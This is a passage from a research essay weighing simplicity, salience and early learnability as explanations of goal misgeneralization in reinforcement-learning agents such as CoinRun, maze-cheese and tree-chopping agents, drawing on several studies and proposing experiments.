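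The experiments show that size and complexity can each decide which feature a classifier uses. They don't show how the two trade off, such as how much larger a feature with four boundaries must be for the classifier to use it over a feature with one. We would need to know this for most of the agents, because their cues differ in both size and complexity.

### Features that are easy to extract

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea with reinforcement learning. The study used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. A target feature in the prompt determined whether a positive or a negative continuation earned reward. In training, a spurious feature accompanied the target. In one task, the target was a rating of at least 6 out of 10, and the spurious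 feature was the word "review" after the rating.

Before the reinforcement learning, Cruz and colleagues measured how easily a probe could learn to detect each feature from the model. They expressed this as a description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the probe and the correct labels. A feature that the probe learns quickly has a short description length and counts as highly extractable.

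In the main comparison, the target and spurious features were always both present or both absent in training, so relying on either would earn the same reward. The researchers then tested the model on prompts with only one of the two features. The model earned more reward on tasks where the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one.

Two of the tasks use the same pair of features with their roles reversed. One feature is a dash at the start of the prompt, which takes 159 to 171 bits, and the other is an even number of spaces among the first 11 tokens, which takes about 900. When the dash was the target, the model relied on it even with no training examples that separated the two features. When the even number of spaces was the target, the model earned high reward on prompts with a dash and an odd number of spaces only when such prompts made up half of the training set.

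Harder targets generally needed more contrary evidence:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Extra bits for the target | Share of contrary prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 61 | 1% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" | 90 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 736 | 50% |

A two-part code predicts this pattern. But the last row is doubtful because, with so many contrary prompts, the model seems to have learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. This earns high reward on the contrary prompts without using the spaces. That leaves two data points, and the results cover only the shares the researchers tried.

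Another reason for caution is that the main comparison uses only six tasks, although Cruz and colleagues report similar results for a larger GPT-2 and for four tasks in which the reward concerned toxic language. They also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. In most tasks, more contrary evidence didn't reliably help with prompts that contained only the target, perhaps because the model had learned how to treat each kind of training prompt separately.

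### Is extractability salience or simplicity?

A dash at the start of a prompt is both more noticeable and easier to describe than an even number of spaces, so that pair can't show whether prominence or simplicity is the better explanation. The pair "film" and "A" is more useful. Each rule checks for a single word, so the two rules tie on a count of terms, but the probe needs 174 bits for "film" and 113 for "A". The difference depends on how GPT-2 already represents those words in their positions.

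That makes extractability a kind of simplicity, measured in a language the network learned in earlier training. It differs from salience, such as size or contrast, because the same prompt can be easy for one model to read and hard for another. However, a probe would usually detect a larger or more frequently repeated cue more easily too, so a high score could mean either that the cue is prominent in the input or that the model has learned to pick it out.

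This measure depends on how quickly the probe learns, so it overlaps with early learnability, as does the measure that Marty and colleagues used for classifiers. But Cruz and colleagues avoid circularity by probing the model before the reinforcement learning that will make it favour one feature.

### A small coin beside a tall wall

In CoinRun, salience breaks the tie between the wall and the coin in favour of the wall, because it is larger. That prediction fits the critic but not the actor, which walked through the wall whenever it could.

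If training never taught the agent to stop, as a defender of salience might again reply, then we also lose the evidence that the wall is the actor's goal, because an agent that keeps moving right would behave the same way.

Prominence can't account for "move right", the goal the agent most likely learned, because that goal has no cue. If we give it a prominence of zero, it comes last and the prediction is wrong, and if we leave it off the list, we have no prediction for it. This problem doesn't arise in the classifier experiments, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is right only half the time when the classes are equally common, whereas an agent that nearly always chooses "right" can collect almost every coin.

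An experiment could enlarge the drawing of the coin in training and then test the agents with the coin moved. The area the agent has to touch should stay the same size. Otherwise, agents would hit the coin by accident more often, which could change what they learn first. If prominence matters, more agents should seek the coin when it is larger, and the critic should respond to it more. If only word counts matter, the size of the drawing should make no difference.

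### Cheese that attracts the agent when it is near

Salience fails even more clearly with the fixed-corner maze agent. The cheese is a distinct yellow object, and no object marks the corner. So salience predicts that the agent will learn to go to the cheese, but it went to the corner.

Prominence has the same flaw as a simplicity ranking made after the result if we can count either the cheese or the maze's outer edges as more prominent. One could argue for the edges because they are long and easy to see, which would make the corner where they meet the more prominent cue. The bird experiment might support this argument, since networks there relied on the background partly because it filled so much of the image.

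The 5-by-5 agent seems to be drawn more to cheese that is close in a straight line, which looks like an effect of salience. A ranking of goals by length doesn't predict this, because "reach the cheese" is the same rule at any distance. But the agent sees the whole maze at once, so the cheese doesn't look larger as the agent approaches. Salience could explain the effect only if objects near the agent in the image influenced it more for some reason other than their size. Convolutional networks might work that way, since their filters combine neighbouring pixels, but this is a guess, and it would explain only the weakest of the three distance effects. The strongest, the effect of the distance from the cheese to the corner, has nothing to do with how visible the cheese is.

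### A gem that survives shrinking

Salience explains the yellow-line experiment better. Shrinking the images could destroy the line's shape but leave its colour. This made colour the more prominent cue in training, so salience predicts that agents will follow colour.

In the test, the gem also survived shrinking better than the line did, but this is separate from any effect of salience on learning. That effect could come only from the training images, which contained no gem.

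This account fits the results from later agents that could see shapes clearly. Brown and Young gave their agents images of 128 by 128 pixels for mazes of 8 by 8 squares, so each object covered far more pixels than in the original mazes. In these agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. Of all the features, the diagonal cross had the strongest effect on what agents pursued and black had the weakest. The rules "go to the red thing" and "go to the cross" are about equally long, so word counts don't predict either result. But the two studies also differ in network, colours and shapes, so a proper test would train the same agents at several image sizes.

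The best evidence from an agent is still the bias toward the repeated dish that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found. Hermann and colleagues count repetition as a form of amplitude, and by their definition six copies of a signal have √6 (about 2.4) times the amplitude of one. Their theory predicts a bias toward the repeated cue when both cues are equally predictive, as the cheese and the dish are on levels that don't distinguish them.

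Salience explains less about the agents that collect too many keys or shields. Those agents have to use both keys and chests, or both shields and apples, so the question is when they stop using one of them. At most, one could argue that the disappearance of the last monster is easy to miss because nothing on the screen marks it.

### Is prominence simplicity in the network's own language?

A defender of simplicity can reply that word counts were always a poor substitute for what matters, which is how much of parameter space each function occupies. A prominent cue should do well by that standard. Suppose a very simple classifier outputs the sign of u a_s z_s + v a_c z_c, with random weights u and v from the same normal distribution. The shortcut contributes more than the core feature, for numbers z of equal size, when |u| a_s is greater than |v| a_c. The probability of this is

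(2/π) arctan(a_s / a_c)

The shortcut's probability is 50% when the amplitudes are equal, 84% when the shortcut's amplitude is 4 times as large, and 99% when it is 64 times as large. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, odds of 99 to 1 mean that the shortcut rule is about 6.6 bits shorter. Enlarging a cue therefore shortens the rule that uses it in this language.

The calculation describes a linear classifier, but it is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' proof that availability doesn't bias linear networks. In their data, a linear classifier has only one best boundary, so simplicity can't affect which boundary it learns. A ReLU network can fit the same examples with many different functions, so availability can bias which one it learns.

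Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, takes a similar view of availability. Paren lists several definitions of a simple feature, including the number of linear pieces, low frequency, the number of weights needed and Kolmogorov complexity. Paren argues that all reflect the amount of information needed to describe a function, so they should usually agree except in specially constructed cases. The experiments therefore use the length of a bit string to set a feature's availability. The label depends on whether a subset of about half the bits contains an even or odd number of 1s, and a longer string gives the network more possible subsets to choose from.

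Paren's own results count against treating length and availability as the same thing. With a fixed number of training steps, a small transformer reliably learned a 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples that it saw repeatedly. When every example was new, it failed on features longer than 10 bits. The function and the network were the same, so the feature's description was too, but it was much easier to learn in one case than in the other. Ease of learning evidently also depends on the training data. The transformer and a plain feedforward network differed as well: the transformer coped better with unreliable features, and the feedforward network coped better with long ones. (The transformer had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so its design may not be the only reason.)

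A single measure combining salience and simplicity could explain both the agents' actor and their critic. A policy that almost always outputs "right" barely depends on the image, so it could occupy a large share of parameter space, and the large wall gives the critic a strong signal. The corner of the maze is harder to explain, because we don't know whether a network needs fewer constraints on its weights to find the corner than to find the cheese.

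The drawback is that we can no longer rank the goals by reading their descriptions. "Go to the coin" might be simple or complex depending on the image size, the colour encoding, the network and what the network has already learned. If an agent chooses a large object, someone could say that the object's size made it simple, and if the agent ignores the object, they could say that the network's language must favour something else.

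Researchers can avoid this by measuring the language before training. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks given two equally predictive features typically favoured the one that a linear probe could more easily read from the untrained network. In CoinRun, researchers could probe untrained networks for coins of several sizes and estimate how often random weights produce a policy that mostly moves right. They would then have to use those measurements to predict how many agents will seek the coin at each size. Without such a prediction, the enlarged-coin experiment could still separate salience from word counts, but any result would fit the combined hypothesis.

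## Does the order of learning explain the cases better?

Researchers can work out a goal's description length or a cue's prominence before training starts, but early learnability depends on what happens during training. The reader who recommended "kinetics rather than energetics" under the 2022 forum post borrowed the terms from chemistry, where energetics concerns which product of a reaction is most stable and kinetics concerns which forms fastest. If the product that forms fastest can't easily turn into the most stable one, the chemist ends up with the one that formed fastest.

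For an agent, the stable product would correspond to the goal that fills the largest share of parameter space, and the fast product to the first behaviour that earns reward. If early learnability is right, this first behaviour shapes what the agent learns next, even if it fills only a small share of parameter space. The comment includes a proposal to study what determines how strongly training pushes a new network toward different rules of thumb, but no experiment.

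### How a head start can decide the goal

A small model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a CoinRun agent has a tendency to run right, of strength u, and a tendency to head for the coin, of strength v. In training the coin lies to the right, so both tendencies push the same way, and the agent goes right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u + v)))

Training strengthens both tendencies in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent goes right. This product measures how much a small change in either tendency would alter the agent's choices. It falls about 25-fold, from 0.25 when p is 50% to 0.0099 when p is 99%, so once the agent nearly always goes right, it learns almost nothing more from these levels.

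Suppose the tendency to run right grows nine times as fast as the attraction to the coin. If both start at zero, u is always nine times v. When p reaches 99%, u + v is about 4.6, so u is 4.14 and v is 0.46. On a test level with the coin to the left, the two tendencies oppose each other, but the agent still goes right with a probability of 97.5%. It has learned a weak attraction to the coin but runs away from it. This is one possible reading of how the real agent behaves. More training on the same levels would not change the nine-to-one ratio.

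The calculation doesn't use the length of either rule, but something must make one tendency grow nine times as fast as the other. Perhaps running right requires changing fewer weights, which is a kind of simplicity. In another game, the tendency with the larger cue might grow faster, which would be an effect of salience. Simplicity and salience may therefore work by making a goal easier to learn early, so early learnability may be part of those explanations as well as a rival to them.

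### Why the first goal is usually a simple one

Networks tend to learn simple functions first. If simple functions fill more of parameter space, one of them is more likely to lie close to a network's random starting weights. Experience from almost any training level can also improve a rule that ignores most of the input.

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained image classifiers on pictures of 30 by 30 pixels, each of which belonged to one of three classes and contained two cues. One cue was a scatter of 27 pixels, spread evenly, bunched in the centre or bunched in a corner. The other was a combination of three small symbols, each a plus or a cross, which also took up 27 pixels. Either cue was enough to identify the class.

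Networks trained on only the scatter needed about 95 passes through the training set, while networks trained on only the symbols needed about 849. A typical network trained on both cues classified 96% of pictures correctly from the scatter alone but only 33% from the symbols alone, which is no better than guessing. The size of the cues can't explain this, since both had the same number of pixels. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that the network learns whichever solution it can reach in fewer steps.

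The experiment can't separate how fast a cue is learned from how simple it is, because Wolnitza and Dellen define a cue's complexity as the number of training iterations needed to learn it. The symbols are probably more complex by other standards too, since a network has to find and identify three shapes that could be anywhere in the picture.

The time a network needs to learn a cue by itself is also a crude guide to when that cue becomes useful. In another version, where the scatter was wrong in 23% of the pictures, the networks used both cues. After about 70 passes, a typical network got 85% right from the symbols alone. The networks evidently learned most of the symbol code in less than a tenth of the time they needed to perfect it.

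Researchers can separate the two hypotheses by saving copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and checking whether its final goal is the first one that earned reward. They can also train for longer to see whether a simpler goal eventually replaces an earlier one that earns the same reward, as the simplicity hypothesis predicts, or the earlier goal stays, as early learnability predicts. The most direct test is to change what an agent learns first by giving it the same tasks in a different order.

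### From chopping every tree to chopping some

The tree-chopping agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* comes with a record of how its behaviour changed during training. It moves around a 10-by-10 grid that holds up to ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops. When there are fewer than ten trees, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

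where n is the number of trees standing. The chance is about 29% with nine trees, 17% with three and 9% with one. With none, a new tree takes a million steps on average.

Shah and colleagues trained a single policy on 256 copies of this grid at once, so the copies count as one run. They published the curves from a run picked at random and report the same pattern with other seeds. Using many copies probably helped the agent recover after it had chopped down nearly all the trees, because even if all 256 grids were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps.

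The researchers measured what the agent had learned at each point in training by testing its policy on grids with a fixed number of trees, where a new tree immediately replaced each one it chopped. A score of 0 meant the agent chopped no faster than a random agent, and a score of 1 meant it matched an agent that always goes for trees. Around the first peak in reward, the score was clearly above zero even with only one to three trees, well before the agent learned to wait for seven.

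"Chop any tree" is shorter than a rule with a threshold, so the agent did learn the simpler goal first. Both hypotheses predict this order, because an unskilled agent rarely thins out the trees and the two rules earn about the same reward at first. The later change doesn't count against either hypothesis, because by then the first rule had stopped earning reward.

It does show that an early goal can be a poor guide to the final one. Someone who stopped the run at the first peak would conclude that the agent chops regardless of how many trees are left, but its later behavior would suggest that it takes the number into account. A collapse in reward caused this change, and an agent that runs right on the CoinRun training levels never experiences one.

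### From the corner to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tracked an agent more like the ones in the maze experiments. Their grid has 11 by 11 open squares and no inner walls. They put the cheese in a random square on a chosen share of the training levels and in the top left corner on the rest. They trained the agent without a critic, using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The grid is so small that they could calculate the agent's regret exactly at any point in training.

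They measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely a trained network's weights must be set. It is defined using the nearby weight settings whose regret exceeds the network's own by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. Each halving therefore adds about 28 bits to the information needed to specify the weights if λ is 28, and about 126 bits if λ is 126. A policy with a low λ works over a wider range of weights than one with a high λ. The researchers estimated λ by randomly moving the weights near their trained values and measuring how much the regret rose on average.

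In the main comparison, the cheese was in a random square on 60% of the levels. Training alternated between plateaus, when the agent's behaviour hardly changed, and fairly sudden transitions. At each transition, regret fell and λ rose. The table gives averages over 25 networks with different seeds.

| Phase | What the agent does | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees | 28 |
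| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it can do so on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The networks varied a good deal in the later phases, with standard deviations of 47 and 85, but the averages are far apart. This is stronger evidence than Wolnitza and Dellen's epoch counts that agents learn simple policies first, because λ describes the weights around a policy, not how long the policy took to learn.

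In phase 1, agents ignore the input, much like an agent that learned to "move right" in CoinRun. Their behavior in phase 2 resembles that of the maze agent trained with cheese in the top right 5-by-5 block, which tended toward the corner but was also drawn to cheese near it. In this grid, agents left both phases because enough of the levels penalized those behaviors. If the cheese is always in the corner, nothing penalizes going to the corner, and the agent never learns to seek the cheese elsewhere.

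Complexity doesn't fully determine the stages, though. When Elliott and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99, which makes a late reward almost as good as an early one, agents trained with the cheese in a random square on 60% or 70% of the levels skipped phase 2. This change affected which policies the agents passed through, even though it didn't make any of those policies longer to describe.

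### What the theory predicts for tied goals

The prediction that complexity should rise in stages comes from a theory of an idealized learner. Elliott and colleagues prove that such a learner prefers regions of parameter space with a low value of

F = nG + λ log n

where n is the number of episodes it has seen and G is the regret. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with high regret can win at first and lose later. The switch comes when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. Between phases 1 and 2, the difference in λ is about 98. If the regrets differed by 0.1 (an invented figure), the switch would come after about 8,900 episodes, and if they differed by 0.01, after about 114,000.

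This is much like the two-part code, which also weighs complexity against a penalty that grows with the data. Elliott and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as arguably a case where a simpler policy wins despite its higher regret. That description fits an agent whose training stops in phase 2, but it doesn't fit CoinRun, where running right has no more regret in training than seeking the coin.

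For goals that earn the same reward, the first term cancels and only λ log n remains. The simpler goal then has an advantage at every n, which grows as training continues. So, contrary to early learnability, the theory predicts that an agent that first learns the more complex of two tied goals will move to the simpler one with enough further training.

It is an open question whether real training works this way. The theory describes a learner that considers all possible weight settings at once, whereas gradient descent moves from one setting to a nearby one and may never reach a better region. Elliott and colleagues say that the relation between the two still has to be worked out. One of their results suggests that gradient descent drifts toward simplicity. In phase 3, λ gradually fell in every run while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. But this drift was between ways of encoding the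 same policy, and changing from one goal to another might be much harder.

### Training on one object and then another

Brown and Young controlled what their agents learned first. Each maze is 8 by 8 squares and contains a black, red or blue object shaped like a diagonal cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring. An agent gains 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape, for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red and black objects. They analysed the behaviour of these 108 agents, 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage, in detail. For their predictive model, they added agents that had trained with an unrewarded object also in the maze, for a total of 298.

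The 276 test pairs came from 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes. Each agent ran 100 mazes per pair, with a limit of 200 steps in each maze.

None of the 108 agents had ever had to choose between objects in training, so their choices might have been erratic. An agent might have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores could predict such choices well, so the 89.73% accuracy of Brown and Young's scores means that the agents had fairly coherent preferences. (That figure leaves out near-ties and is an average over the full set of agents, not just the 108.)

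The agents' preferences depended on the whole course of training, not just the last stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. On average, agents trained in two stages were much more attracted to features that appeared only in the first stage than comparable agents that had never trained on those features were.

When the two objects shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". The early-learnability hypothesis predicts this result, because the agent already went to red things and could collect the new reward without learning about crosses. The training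 curves support this explanation. Reward often dropped when the object changed, but it did not drop in some runs where the agent already pursued a feature of the new object.

### How earlier values block later ones

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features to get v, the value of the object. Training on an object raises the values of its features until v reaches a target, 1/τ. If φ lists the object's features, the model's internal variables w change by

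Δw = (1/τ − v) × Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

The saliency matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. In the simplest version, every feature gains value equally fast and affects no others, all values start at zero, and the target is 1. Training on a red diamond then adds 0.5 each to red and diamond. If the agent next trains on a red cross, the cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so red and cross split the remaining 0.5 and each gain 0.25.

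| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the last two rows, the value of red increases, the shape from the first stage keeps its value, and the shape from the second stage gets half the value it would have had by itself. Reversing the order therefore swaps the values of the two shapes. If the objects share no features, such as a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end up at 0.5 in either order. Likewise, Brown and Young found strong order effects in their agents only when the two objects shared a feature.

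The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with versions that left out parts of it. The losses in the table measure how far the predicted choices were from the real ones, so lower is better. For the last column, they fitted each model only to single-stage agents and used it to predict the choices of two-stage agents.

| Model | Loss when fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents |
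|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores the first stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random guess | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages makes hardly any difference when the models are fitted to all the agents. An agent's preferences seem to depend a lot on which objects it has trained on and only a little on which came first.

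This is weaker evidence against early learnability than it looks, because the order could matter for only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents. Of the others, 48 trained on objects with no common feature and 8 trained on the same object twice. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't fully capture the effects of order. In the harder test (last column), the model that ignores order falls further behind.

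### Which hypothesis do these agents favour?

Salience explains the most. In the fitted model, training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red, and training on a black cross raises the value of crosses nearly seven times as much as the value of black. Word counts predict no such difference. Shape doesn't always win, though. The agent that trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. (Earlier maze agents that seemed to follow colour had much smaller images to work with.)

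The saliency matrix comes from the agents' own choices, though, so it can't explain why the cross has such a strong effect. Black is a better case, because we have an independent reason to expect it to be weak. The maze walls are also black, so a black object stands out less.

The matrix also describes how fast features gain value, so an agent in this model learns to pursue salient features early. The results can't show whether salience matters by itself or only because it speeds up learning. Brown and Young measured preferences only at the end of training, so they don't report which feature an agent began to pursue first.

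Early learnability explains the cases best when the objects share a feature. Two agents trained on the same red cross, in the same kind of maze and for the same reward, value crosses differently because one already pursued red things. A ranking of goals by length can't explain why reversing the stages changes the outcome, since the agents train on the same two objects either way. But the researchers imposed the order here, whereas CoinRun has only one task. The result therefore shows that a head start can matter, but not that one decided the CoinRun agent's goal.

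The simplicity prediction gets little support, at least when we measure simplicity by counting words. With one object in each maze, "go to the object" would earn full reward and is shorter than "go to the red cross", so agents should often have pursued any object they found. But they typically didn't pursue most objects, although agents that had trained on more features pursued more of them. A defender of the prediction could plausibly reply that "object" may not be a simple idea for a network that has to recognize objects from pixels, but this hasn't been tested.

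All of these results come from one network design and one seed per agent. Each stage lasted only 3 million steps, while Langosco and colleagues typically used 200 million. Brown and Young acknowledge that both salience and earlier values might matter less after much longer training.

### The coin and corner agents during training

The studies of the CoinRun agent and the fixed-corner maze agent describe the agents after training but don't report what they did at successive checkpoints on levels where the coin or cheese had moved, so we can't tell whether "move right" came first or replaced something else. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with ten seeds and evaluated each agent periodically during training, but only to find the version that earned the most reward. They ran the moved-coin tests on that version alone.

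Checkpoints would still not distinguish the two explanations, because both simplicity and early learnability predict that a CoinRun agent will soon learn to run right and keep doing so. Reversing the usual order of learning would be more informative. Researchers could first train an agent with coins all over the level until it reliably seeks them, then continue with the coin always at the right-hand end. In this second stage, seeking the coin and running right earn the same reward. The agent should keep seeking coins if early learnability is correct, but gradually switch to just running right if simplicity is, with more agents switching the longer the second stage lasts.

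The small cheese grid would be the easiest place to try this. An agent that has reached phase 3 could continue training with the cheese always in the top left corner, where the phase 2 policy would earn just as much reward. The researchers would need to estimate λ again for both policies, because it depends on which levels count toward the regret. They could then check whether the agents return to the corner, and whether those with the largest gap in λ return soonest.
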